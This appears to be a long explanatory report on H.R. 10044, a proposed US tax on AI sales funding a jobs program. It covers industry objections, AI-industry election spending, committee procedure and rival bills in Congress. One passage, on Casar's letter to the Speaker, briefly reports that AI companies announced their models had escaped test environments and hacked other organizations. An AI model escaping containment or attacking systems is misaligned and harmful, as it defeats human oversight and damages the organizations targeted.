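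In April, OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper suggested relying more on taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns," and exploring "taxes related to automated labor," according to excerpts in Fortune (2026). It also proposed safety-net programs that would start automatically, a public wealth fund that AI companies would help start, and trials of a 32-hour working week. Sam Altman called the paper a starting point, not a prescription, The Next Web (2026) reported.

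The automatic programs in OpenAI's paper resemble the bill's unemployment trigger, but the taxes are quite different. A developer with $20 billion in revenue and no profit would owe $600 million under H.R. 10044 and nothing under a higher corporate income tax. OpenAI could therefore sincerely support its own paper and still find Casar's tax much too expensive. A tax on "automated labor" might cost it more, but the excerpts give no rate or definition.

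Altman also met Bernie Sanders in June to discuss a public stake in OpenAI, and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Giving the government shares would reduce existing owners' stakes but, unlike an excise tax, would not take cash out of the company every year.

These proposals make it hard for the industry to argue that taxing AI is absurd in principle, because a chief executive whose company would have to pay the tax has suggested the same starting rate. However, none of them counts as support for the bill.

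### The business case against a token tax

The best-known business critics of token taxes made their arguments in the spring, before the bill existed. Many of them were responding to the investor Mark Cuban, who had proposed his own token tax. The AI Daily Brief collected the objections on May 28, the day Casar published his plan.

David Friedman wrote the most detailed reply to Cuban. He pointed out that a million tokens might produce spam or a valuable legal analysis, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of the work's value. His objection also applies partly to H.R. 10044, because a customer generating spam and one generating legal analysis would bear the same tax if they paid the same price for the same model. But excise taxes generally don't depend on how the buyer uses the product. Gasoline tax, for example, is the same whatever the purpose of the trip.

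He also noted that the same text takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some languages with little training data. A fixed charge per token would penalize people who use those languages. Under the bill, the tax at 3 percent would be 7.5 cents on a Mandarin document that cost $2.50 to process, and 3 cents on the same document in English, which cost $1. The Mandarin customer would pay more tax only because the developer already charged more.

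Third, Friedman said token prices had fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. At that pace, customers would need to use 200 times as many tokens each year for the bill's token tax to raise the same amount.

Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, asked people to "imagine a bit tax in 1995." A few economists did propose one in the 1990s, as a charge on each bit of data sent over a network, which would have become ruinous once people began to stream video. That is a good argument against a fixed charge per token but a poor one against a small percentage of the price, because the internet grew even though Americans who went online by dial-up in 1995 were already paying a 3 percent federal excise tax on their telephone service.

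Ryan Petersen, chief executive of the freight company Flexport, gave the idea a "2026 Dumbest Economic Thinking Award." The award is a fair sign of how some founders feel, but it isn't an argument against the idea.

The AI Daily Brief, which takes the idea of an AI tax seriously, raised the concern that a token tax would favor big companies over small ones. Large customers can negotiate discounts or run their own models. Under H.R. 10044, a discount would reduce the tax only in proportion to the price. Avoiding the tax by running an open-weight model would be a bigger advantage, because only a large customer would save enough to pay the engineers needed to run it. A company that spends $100,000 a year on tokens would save at most $3,000 in tax.

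The most politically important objection is that the tax would favor foreign AI. Friedman called a tax on American providers a subsidy for their foreign competitors, because business customers would send their requests abroad. Palmer Luckey's complaint about foreign models rests on the same idea.

Under H.R. 10044, the seller's location would matter more than the model's origin. An American cloud company that rented out a Chinese model would owe the tax as a seller of access, just as it would for an American model. The tax would be easier to avoid in Friedman's case, where an American customer buys directly from a foreign seller and the Treasury has trouble collecting from that seller.

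An insurer with a $50 million token bill could save up to $1.5 million a year that way at the starting rates. But it would have to send its customers' data abroad, and 3 percent is small compared with the price differences between models, so most insurers would probably stay. At an assumed crisis rate of 12 percent, the saving would be $6 million, and more might leave.

European countries have dealt with a similar problem in their value-added taxes by requiring businesses that buy digital services from foreign companies to report the tax themselves. PolicyRisk mentions no such rule in the bill. Adding one would answer much of the objection, but it would not help American developers that sell abroad.

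### Election spending

AI companies and investors have been much more active in elections than in the debate over this bill. AI developers and a few wealthy executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the November elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Dark money groups don't have to disclose their donors. In July, Quartz had put the industry's commitments through super PACs at $265 million or more. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

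The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, the larger one, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also major donors, according to Stan. Public First favors stricter safeguards, and Anthropic is one of its important backers. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million himself. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

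Public First has spent money in support of safety rules, so one activist exaggerated in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." But supporting safety rules doesn't imply a willingness to pay a tax, and neither network is known to have spent money for or against H.R. 10044.

Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties. Common Dreams, using figures from AI Money Watch, listed the five it had spent the most to help by early August:

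- Jesse Jackson Jr., a former Democratic congressman who lost a primary in Illinois
- Melissa Bean, another former Democratic member from Illinois, who won hers
- Ben McAdams, a Democrat running in Utah
- Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York
- James Kingston, a Republican who won a primary in Georgia

It spent more than $1 million on each of the Democrats and over $960,000 on Kingston.

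Leading the Future's most expensive campaign was against a Democrat, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation. Sledge gave a slightly lower figure for the combined spending on Bores, $21.3 million, which was 42 percent of what the two networks had spent on primaries.

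After that, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest effort in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to help the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." In the closest races, most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million and finished the campaign with just over $20 million.

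Those defeats don't prove that AI money hurts candidates. Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), so many Republicans would have lost even without AI money. Voters' anger about data centers is clearer in the ballot measures, where they rejected the projects in 40 of 41 cases. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

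In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. She argued that such groups use easy wins to inflate their records, and that much of their power over Congress depends on members' fear of them. By that reasoning, the November results made it a little safer for a Democrat to sign an AI tax bill. But the donors could replace the money quickly, and they would have a strong reason to spend more if the bill had a serious chance of passing. The tax on one developer with $10 billion in revenue would be almost four times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races in 2026.

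On the day he introduced the bill, Casar had asked Democrats to refuse the industry's help. In an interview with MS NOW, he criticized Leading the Future and "AI billionaires that are lobbying for no regulation." He predicted that such donors would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC is today," a reference to the pro-Israel lobbying group. He argued that Democrats should side with the large majority of voters who want AI rules, "even if it means we don't win over all the money."

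Casar's request is hard to follow fully. Candidates can turn down a donation or an endorsement, but they can only ask a super PAC to stop buying advertisements for them. Casar also directed his remarks at donors who oppose regulation. This puts Public First in an awkward position because its supporters want more regulation, but some of its money comes from people whose company would owe the tax.

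### Republicans and the White House

Neither the White House nor any Republican in Congress appears to have commented on H.R. 10044, but their views on AI taxes in general are easier to find.

The Trump administration has tried to limit the rules that AI companies face. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws, as Fortune reported. In a March 2026 framework, the White House recommended that Congress pass a national law to override many of the state laws. On jobs, it recommended training and more research on how AI changes work, but did not propose a tax on AI companies. The administration and the bill's sponsors therefore agree on little beyond the need for the government to study the problem.

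Republicans have not always sided with the industry. Much of the industry wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that proposal from the tax and spending bill. Casar complained in The American Prospect that this failed attempt was the only major AI proposal to advance in this Congress. It is much easier, however, for a Republican to protect state laws than to vote for a new federal tax.

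Most Republicans in Congress have signed a pledge, written by the group Americans for Tax Reform, to oppose tax increases. The pledge covers income tax rates and the loss of deductions, so a new excise tax might not break it, but few members would want to rely on that distinction in a primary. The party had also just cut business taxes in the 2025 law, and H.R. 10044 would raise them for some of the country's most valuable companies.

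Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, argued against AI taxes in comments to Roll Call in June. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down," he said, adding that the work would move elsewhere. He said he would rather have decisions about advanced AI made in the United States "than in China."

Economists have studied whether AI work would move abroad. Rounds also worries that a tax would leave American developers with less money to improve their models. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in revenue and spends $20 billion a year on computing. At the starting rate, the tax would equal 1.5 percent of its computing budget, which would be very unlikely to decide a race with China. At an assumed rate of 12 percent, the tax would equal 6 percent of that budget, and the company might owe it in a recession, when investors would be least willing to make up the shortfall.

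Casar replies that a country with mass unemployment is not leading the world. Rounds judges leadership by where companies develop the most advanced AI, and Casar by whether Americans still have work. A voter who cares about both would need to know how much the tax slows development at each rate, which neither man has estimated.

Josh Hawley of Missouri is the best-known Republican senator to share the sponsors' worries. He has a bill that would require employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. When Roll Call asked him about the push to tax AI companies, he called it "not bad." He said working people should have a say in how companies adopt AI and whether data centers come to their towns. He also said Congress should look for other ways to make the companies serve "the public good."

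That was more than five weeks before Casar introduced H.R. 10044, and Hawley did not name a rate or say what he would tax. Other Republicans worried about AI and jobs have preferred milder measures. Jim Banks of Indiana and Jon Husted of Ohio joined two Democrats on a Senate bill to improve the tracking of layoffs and study retraining, and Mike Lawler of New York wants a tax credit for employers who train their staff. No Republican in Congress is known to have endorsed a tax on AI companies.

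## Where the bill stands in committee

Republicans chair both House committees that received H.R. 10044, and neither committee appears to have acted on it. PolicyRisk's copy of the bill's record, dated August 24, 2026, lists it as introduced, with three cosponsors and no recorded votes. That copy would not include a cosponsor who joined in the fall. There is no sign of a subcommittee referral, hearing, committee vote, cost estimate or matching Senate bill since August 24.

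### Which committee controls what

On the day Casar introduced the bill, the House referred it to the Committee on Education and Workforce and also to the Committee on Ways and Means, which writes tax law. The Speaker has the formal power to refer bills, but in practice the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, decides by matching each provision to the subjects that the committees cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*.

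When a bill goes to more than one committee, the primary committee is the one that covers its main subject. For H.R. 10044, the Congressional Record lists Education and Workforce first and Ways and Means "in addition." The Parliamentarian therefore seems to have treated the bill as mainly a jobs bill, despite its official title.

Education and Workforce would handle the new agency, the grants, the pay and leave rules, and the training money. The U.S. Congress entry for the bill cites six sections of federal labor law and two of education law, all within that committee's jurisdiction. Ways and Means would handle the tax rates, the exemptions, and the rules on who owes the tax.

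The trust fund is harder to assign to a committee. The nearest comparison is the Highway Trust Fund, where Ways and Means has authority over the revenue and the transportation committee can commit money to particular projects. If the House divided the AI fund the same way, Ways and Means would decide how the tax money went in and Education and Workforce would decide what it paid for. The bill was not referred to the Appropriations Committee, but that committee would have a say every year if the agency needed annual approval to spend the money.

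Double referrals are not unusual. Members introduced 26 House bills on August 6. Six went to more than one committee, and a bill on wildfires went to nine.

Referral to two committees makes a compromise harder. Each committee receives the whole bill but may change only the parts in its own field, and any member can object on the House floor if a committee goes further. Education and Workforce could not lower the tax rate to win over a doubtful member, and Ways and Means could not raise the minimum pay for grant-funded jobs. Both chairs would need to agree to a deal that traded a lower tax for a smaller program. Because the tax funds the program, one committee's approval of its part would be of little use if the other committee refused.

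Education and Workforce, the primary committee, has more power to block H.R. 10044 than Ways and Means would. The Speaker rarely sets a deadline for a primary committee, so Education and Workforce can keep the bill until the Congress ends. If it finishes with the bill, the Speaker would usually give Ways and Means a deadline, and the committee would automatically lose the bill if it missed the deadline. The difference hardly matters under Mike Johnson, a Republican, because he has no reason to make Ways and Means act quickly on a tax increase.

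### The votes on the committees

A bill normally leaves committee after a meeting called a markup. The chair schedules the meeting, members propose and vote on amendments, and a majority then votes to send the bill to the full House. Most bills never leave committee because the chair doesn't schedule a markup.

Tim Walberg of Michigan chairs the House Education and Workforce Committee, and Bobby Scott of Virginia is its senior Democrat. The committee's roster, *Full Committee*, lists 21 Republicans and 16 Democrats, including Casar. If every member voted, Casar would need all the other Democrats and three Republicans for a majority.

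His position on Ways and Means is worse because neither he nor any of the bill's three cosponsors is a member, so none of them can argue for it in the committee's meetings or offer an amendment there. The chair, Jason Smith of Missouri, helped write the 2025 tax law. Even an AI-related tax cut has moved slowly in his committee. The AI Workforce Training Act, which would create a tax credit for training, went to Ways and Means on February 13 and was still there in June, according to PolicySoup's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026).

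### The "AI-Ready America" hearings

Between January and July 2026, the Education and Workforce Committee and its subcommittees held at least seven hearings under the title "Building an AI-Ready America." All of them took place before Casar introduced H.R. 10044, so they show the committee majority's views on AI and work but not its views on the bill.

Walberg opened the series on January 14. He said that many education and workforce policies came from "a different era," but that the goal "should not be to rush into sweeping new rules and regulations," according to WSJM's *Walberg leads hearing on AI in Washington* (2026). He wanted to help schools, employers and training providers keep up. In *Opening Statement of Rep. Tim Walberg* (2026), he also played down the idea that AI is a sudden disruption, saying that much of the technology has existed for decades and that the main change is how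 many people can now use it.

One of the four witnesses that day was Chaya Nayak, who runs OpenAI's certifications and jobs platform, according to *House Holds Hearing on Building an AI-Ready America* (2026) by ACTE, an association for career and technical education. A Microsoft executive testified at a February 24 hearing on teaching, listed in the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Building an AI-Ready America* (2026). The committee has heard from two companies that would probably owe the tax, but about schools and skills rather than taxation.

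Two hearings dealt most directly with AI at work. ACTE's *House Holds Hearing on AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that on February 3, Democrats talked about protecting workers from job losses and from employers' misuse of AI, while Republicans talked about using AI to strengthen the economy. Two of the four witnesses were from Littler Mendelson and Fisher Phillips, law firms that represent employers. On April 15, the Workforce Protections Subcommittee held a hearing on AI's economic effects on workers and employers. The House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Building an AI-Ready America* (2026) notice for that day lists witnesses including a lawyer from another employer-side firm, an executive from an association of corporate human resources chiefs and one advocate for workers. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses at House hearings, so the lists are a fair guide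 to whose problems Walberg's side wanted to discuss.

The March 4 hearing came closest to addressing the policy in Casar's bill. A subcommittee argued that employers, rather than the federal government, should lead job training, according to Legis1's *House Panel Pushes Employer-Led Training as AI Reshapes the American Workforce* (2026). The bill would put a federal agency, the Work Protection Administration, in charge of both training money and new jobs. A Republican who agreed with the subcommittee about training would be even less likely to want the government to pay for the jobs.

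Dave Duke, chief product officer of the textbook publisher McGraw Hill's higher education business, was among the witnesses at a June 3 hearing on higher education (*Statement of Dr. Dave Duke*, 2026). The committee then held a July 24 hearing in Augusta, Georgia, on "How AI Is Creating Opportunities Across America's Workforce," according to the *House of Representatives Schedule* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Casar introduced his bill less than two weeks later, on the opposite premise that AI could eliminate millions of jobs.

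Walberg also called the 172,000 jobs the economy added in May "proof that when government gets out of the way, businesses grow," in a statement from the House Education and Workforce Committee (2026). A chair with this view is unlikely to schedule a markup for a public jobs program while hiring is healthy. If unemployment rose sharply, he might face more pressure to schedule one.

Ways and Means can hold hearings on an AI tax too, but there is no sign that it has held one on this bill.

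### Casar's letter to the Speaker

Four days after Casar introduced the bill, he and Delia Ramirez of Illinois led a letter urging Johnson to hold a different kind of hearing, in which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify in public and under oath (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). They also wanted Congress to hear from independent experts.

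The immediate reason was safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organizations, and the letter asked what had gone wrong and whether the companies had been negligent. It also warned that AI could displace millions of workers and said Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the dangers. The quoted parts of the letter do not mention H.R. 10044 or a tax.

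Seventeen other members signed:

- **Arizona:** Yassamin Ansari and Adelita Grijalva
- **California:** Ro Khanna
- **Illinois:** Jesús "Chuy" García
- **Maryland:** April McClain Delaney
- **Massachusetts:** Stephen Lynch and James McGovern
- **Michigan:** Rashida Tlaib
- **New York:** Nydia Velázquez
- **North Carolina:** Valerie Foushee
- **Pennsylvania:** Summer Lee
- **Texas:** Joaquin Castro, Jasmine Crockett and Sylvia Garcia
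- **Vermont:** Becca Balint
- **Virginia:** Jennifer McClellan
- **District of Columbia:** Eleanor Holmes Norton, a nonvoting delegate

All 19 signers, including the two leaders, are Democrats. Sara Jacobs, who introduced the tax bill, H.R. 10044, with Casar, is not among them. By August 24, only Casar, Foushee and Khanna had also put their names to the bill. The other 16 had asked for a hearing to question the companies, which commits a member to much less than cosponsoring a tax. Casar could still reasonably ask them to cosponsor next, and two of them, Grijalva and Lee, serve with him on Education and Workforce.

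It is unclear whether Johnson replied. Even if he had agreed, the hearings might have done little to advance the bill, because other committees handle most questions about escaped models.

### Going around the committees

Members can force a vote on a bill that a committee won't release by using a discharge petition. The House made the procedure difficult on purpose, since it lets members act without the committee, the Rules Committee or the majority's leaders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) explains. An earlier edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2019), gives the steps:

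1. The bill must have been in committee for at least 30 legislative days. A legislative day runs from the time the House convenes until it next adjourns.
2. A member files the petition, and 218 members, a majority of the full House, sign it.
3. The motion then waits at least seven more legislative days.
4. A member who signed announces that they will call it up, and the Speaker schedules it within two legislative days.
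5. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes and votes on it. If it passes, the House can take up the bill itself.

This direct method would be awkward for H.R. 10044. Because it is a tax bill, members could offer amendments to each section, and opponents could try to cut the rates or remove the unemployment trigger in separate votes.

Supporters of a bill can avoid this by writing a resolution that sets the terms of debate, then petitioning to discharge the Rules Committee from considering that resolution. The resolution can order a vote on a bill that no committee has approved, so one petition would let H.R. 10044 bypass both Walberg and Smith. Jamie Raskin of Maryland used this method for an unrelated bill in the Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 24* (2026), filed on June 29.

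Nobody is known to have filed a discharge petition for H.R. 10044. But members have used the procedure unusually often in this Congress, including once against Walberg's committee, over the Faster Labor Contracts Act. That bill, which the House passed on June 9, would bring in federal mediators if a new union and an employer had no contract after 90 days, and then an arbitrator if necessary. Walberg had argued that the government should stay out of such negotiations, and his committee's Republicans circulated a sheet urging members to vote no.

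Seven Republicans joined every House Democrat to bring the pro-union bill to the floor by petition (Meyerson, *How a Pro-Worker Bill May Advance in the House*, 2026). The petition was the seventh of the session to reach 218 signatures (CBS News, *House passes pro-union bill after 20 Republicans defy party*, 2026). In 2019, the Congressional Research Service counted only a handful of bills that had reached the floor this way in recent decades. The bill passed 230 to 193, with 20 Republicans in favor (NPR, *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans*, 2026).

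The labor bill is a precedent that offers Casar only limited encouragement. Democrats had united behind it before it reached the floor, which they have not done for H.R. 10044, and it imposed no tax. A Republican would take a much bigger risk by defying the leadership over a new tax than over union contracts.

### The time left

The House usually holds two very short sessions a week when members are away, and each counts as a legislative day. Even at that pace, the 30-day wait would have ended in the third week of November, so a member could probably file a petition now.

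Supporters have almost no time to use a discharge petition. If 218 members signed on Monday, December 7, and the House met every weekday, the motion could not come up before about December 16. The House also bars discharge motions in the last six days of a session, a period that would begin on December 13 if members finished for the year on December 18. The Rules Committee method would take even longer, because the resolution must wait seven legislative days before anyone can file the petition. With the seven-day wait afterward, the motion could not come up until Christmas Day.

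The bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, as will every other bill that has not become law, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Most bills end this way; in the previous Congress, 274 of roughly 16,000 bills became law, a little under 2 percent. That figure understates how many ideas succeed, because Congress often copies part of one bill into another. The $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics could pass as part of a spending bill, but the tax and the jobs program are much too large and contested to pass unnoticed.

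Casar also introduced H.R. 10044 late, 150 days before the end of a two-year Congress, with an August recess and an election campaign still to come. Even a bill that the committee chairs supported would have had trouble getting through two committees, the House and the Senate in that time.

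## Other 2026 proposals in Congress on AI and work

Members of Congress made more than a dozen other proposals about AI and work between November 2025 and October 2026. Several have a Republican sponsor, unlike H.R. 10044, and most of those would gather information or subsidize training. The plans to make AI companies pay come mainly from Democrats and from Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them.

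### Measuring job losses

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. According to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, the bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. Each report would be due within 30 days of the quarter's end, and the Labor Department would publish the results.

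The hiring figures matter as much as the layoff figures. If a bank lays off 200 clerks and hires 50 people to check the AI's work, the net loss is 150 jobs. The data would be weakened because each employer decides whether AI was the reason. A company trying to impress investors may credit AI for ordinary cost-cutting, and one that fears bad publicity may blame a weak market. According to the American Action Forum, another workforce data bill, S. 4476, would let the Labor Department seek a court order against participating organizations that knowingly misrepresent their figures. Such misrepresentation would be hard to prove, because most layoffs have more than one cause.

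In December 2025, Republicans Jim Banks and Jon Husted joined Democrats Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper on the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. Companies that carried out a mass layoff would have to disclose it if AI had played a substantial part in the decision, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny*. This requirement is lighter than Hawley and Warner's because it would apply only when a company cut many jobs at once. The Labor Department would also hire AI experts and set up a research hub.

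More unusually, the bill would pay for better forecasts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would get $7 million over five years for a competition to develop tests of how well AI can do particular tasks or occupations. The National Science Foundation would get $6 million for prizes for accurate short-term predictions about AI and the labor market. Congress could compare a series of six-month predictions with the results and learn which forecasters to trust, whereas forecasts of mass unemployment in five years can't be checked until it is too late to prepare. H.R. 10044 would authorize far more for measurement, $100 million over five years, but all of it would go to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

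Banks also worked with Senators Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, on the AI DATA Act. It would authorize and modernize federal labor market surveys, according to Kelly's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*. Better surveys could show changes that employers' layoff reports miss, such as shorter hours for people who keep their jobs.

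In the House, Sara Jacobs, one of H.R. 10044's sponsors, has a bill with Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, and James Moylan, a Republican, that would require large employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. Moylan's support makes the bill bipartisan, but as Guam's delegate he can't vote on final passage. Tim Walberg, who chairs the committee in charge of H.R. 10044, has his own labor statistics bill, so labor data is one of the few subjects on which he and Casar both want to legislate.

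Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced a study bill on June 24. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, would estimate how many jobs AI has destroyed and created since 2022. It would break the figures down by place, industry, occupation, sex and race, which could reveal local losses that H.R. 10044's national unemployment trigger would miss. The GAO would also look at how employers use AI to monitor workers. Foushee's office lists two groups that endorsed the bill, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, both better known for work on AI safety than on labor.

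### Studying what to do about it

Warner and Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who opposes AI taxes, proposed the Economy of the Future Commission Act. Jacobs and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version. The act would create a commission to report on AI's likely effects on jobs and the economy within seven months and recommend legislation within 13, according to MeriTalk. The commission would also study schools, worker training, competition with other countries and the government's use of AI.

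Jacobs said Congress needs to find out whether young people's fears about AI "are well-founded." She also sponsors H.R. 10044, which would impose the tax without waiting for the answer. The two positions are compatible if the tax is a form of insurance, but the bills' schedules are poorly coordinated. If Congress had passed all three bills from Jacobs and Casar on the same day, H.R. 10044's tax would probably begin a year later, just as the GAO study came due. The commission's recommendations would arrive a month after that, assuming its deadline also ran from enactment.

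A commission can help members agree on facts before they argue about remedies. Members can also use it as an excuse to do nothing for 13 months, and Congress could ignore its advice. Rounds can support this commission without accepting that AI companies should pay for anything.

### Training workers

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have proposed the AI Workforce Training Act, which would give employers a tax credit for teaching employees to use AI. The credit would equal 30 percent of what an employer spends on the training, up to $2,500 per employee each year.

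The bill counts both course fees and the employee's wages during the course toward the credit. If a hospital sent a nurse who earns $40 an hour on a 40-hour course that costs $1,000, the total would be $2,600 and the credit $780. The hospital would also lose $780 of its usual deductions, which would raise its tax by about $164 at the 21 percent corporate rate, so its net saving from the credit would be about $616.

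That might persuade some employers, but others would collect the credit for training they had planned anyway. The credit also covers only training for people on an employer's payroll. It might help a paralegal keep her job by learning to work with AI, but it wouldn't help her after a layoff, when H.R. 10044's training money and job grants would.

Democratic senators Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, Adam Schiff of California and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware proposed direct grants in December 2025, with no Republican cosponsors at the start. Their bill would authorize up to $160 million for training and recruiting teachers in advanced technology and up to $90 million for the workers AI affects most, Nextgov reported. Both amounts were for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, so a new version would need new dates.

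### Taxing data centers

On August 6, the day Casar introduced H.R. 10044, Ron Wyden of Oregon published a white paper on taxing data centers. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax bills. He proposed ending three federal tax breaks for data centers, including the immediate deduction of equipment costs, and adding an excise tax on their operators' gross receipts. He asked for comments by August 31, particularly on how to spend the revenue, and expected to publish a discussion draft in the fall, Leddy reported.

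Wyden's own priority is to help people harmed by AI. In June, an aide told Roll Call that he was interested in a "wage-security" program for employees who lose their jobs to AI, with technology companies paying for it. On October 23 he introduced a bill that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. H.R. 10044 also responds automatically to unemployment, but by raising a tax.

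Warner's July bill, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S. 5054), would stop businesses with AI data centers from deducting the full cost of new equipment in the first year, according to the Tax Foundation. They would still deduct the full cost over time, so they would lose only the benefit of deducting it sooner. For a company that buys $1 billion worth of servers, the full deduction saves $210 million in tax in the first year. On the ordinary five-year schedule for computers, the company would save $42 million in the first year and the rest over the following five. At 5 percent interest, the delay would cost it about $17 million in total. A developer with $570 million in AI revenue would owe about $17 million every year under H.R. 10044.

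Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a simpler tax in the House a few days after Casar's bill. Her Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102, would charge data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million.

Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used that much electricity in 2023, so her figure may be too low for 2026. The money could pay for public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup, and infrastructure. Some of that work would create jobs, but the bill is mainly meant to repay communities for living with data centers.

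In a Time column in May, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed an excise tax on data centers' energy use. Bloomberg Tax's *Elizabeth Warren Demands AI Legislation Include Tax* (2026) covered the proposal on May 28, the same day that Casar's article on taxing AI appeared. Warren would also tax large fortunes and strengthen the minimum tax on corporations. She wants the money to help pay for health care, education and a guaranteed good job for every American, so her goals include Casar's but go far beyond them. There is no known bill for her energy tax.

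An energy tax would be easier to calculate than H.R. 10044's tax because electricity meters already measure use in a standard unit. Nobody would have to define a token or decide which part of an office software subscription is for AI. But an electricity tax would also fall on data centers that stream films, unless the law limited it to AI. It would also shrink as chips became more efficient. If a developer halved the electricity it needed for each answer and kept its prices the same, its energy tax would fall by half, while its tax under H.R. 10044 would not change. Replacing 1,000 people with a very efficient model would therefore add little to energy tax revenue.

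### Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, seven weeks after H.R. 10044. "No one else is coming to the rescue," he told the Senate two days earlier, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*. The bill would create an AI Horizon Fund and three new taxes on the largest technology companies:

- a tax on revenue from digital advertising
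- a tax on AI use, based on the amount of data that AI generates
- a tax on AI companies' "excess profits"

The mix of taxes would reach both profitable and unprofitable companies. Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, would start paying at once. An unprofitable developer such as OpenAI would owe the tax on AI use but nothing on excess profits until it had some. The advertising tax would also make the fund less dependent on AI sales than H.R. 10044's trust fund, although advertising is only loosely linked to layoffs caused by AI.

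The bill taxes AI use by units of "computational processing," but it defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data, as the tax columnist Leahey (2026) pointed out in October. Ten kilobytes hold about 1,700 words of plain English text. A one-megabyte picture would count as 100 units, as much as two ordinary novels. The same picture saved as a smaller file would count as fewer units, even though producing it took the same computation. A model might also compute for an hour before giving a yes-or-no answer, which takes up only a few bytes.

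A kilobyte is at least the same size at every company, unlike a token. H.R. 10044 avoids the problem of units by taxing value.

Kelly's fund would start with a $30 billion appropriation from Congress, so its programs could begin before the tax money came in. Casar's trust fund would take ten years to collect that much if H.R. 10044 raised $3 billion a year, the amount it would raise from $100 billion in annual AI sales. Kelly's fund would repay the Treasury over time, but if its taxes raised less than expected, repayment would take much of its income. Kelly's office did not immediately answer when Roll Call asked how much it expected the taxes to raise.

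A council of AI experts, including people from unions, universities and training organizations, would oversee the fund. The money would support training, small businesses, higher unemployment benefits, and grants for paid service jobs that lead to careers. The grants would favor work that depends on human judgment, trust or physical presence, similar to the work H.R. 10044 would pay for. O'Sullivan reported that some of the fund's money would also help meet the growing need for power and water.

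Senator Mark Kelly's list of supporters is longer than Casar's and closer to the center of the party. His *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary; Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics; and Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft. Kelly had less success in Congress, where the bill had no cosponsors the day after he introduced it.

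### Bernie Sanders's public ownership plan

Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825, would take shares instead of cash, giving the government half of every large AI company through what he calls a one-time tax. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned investment fund. Alaska has had one since 1976. It invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

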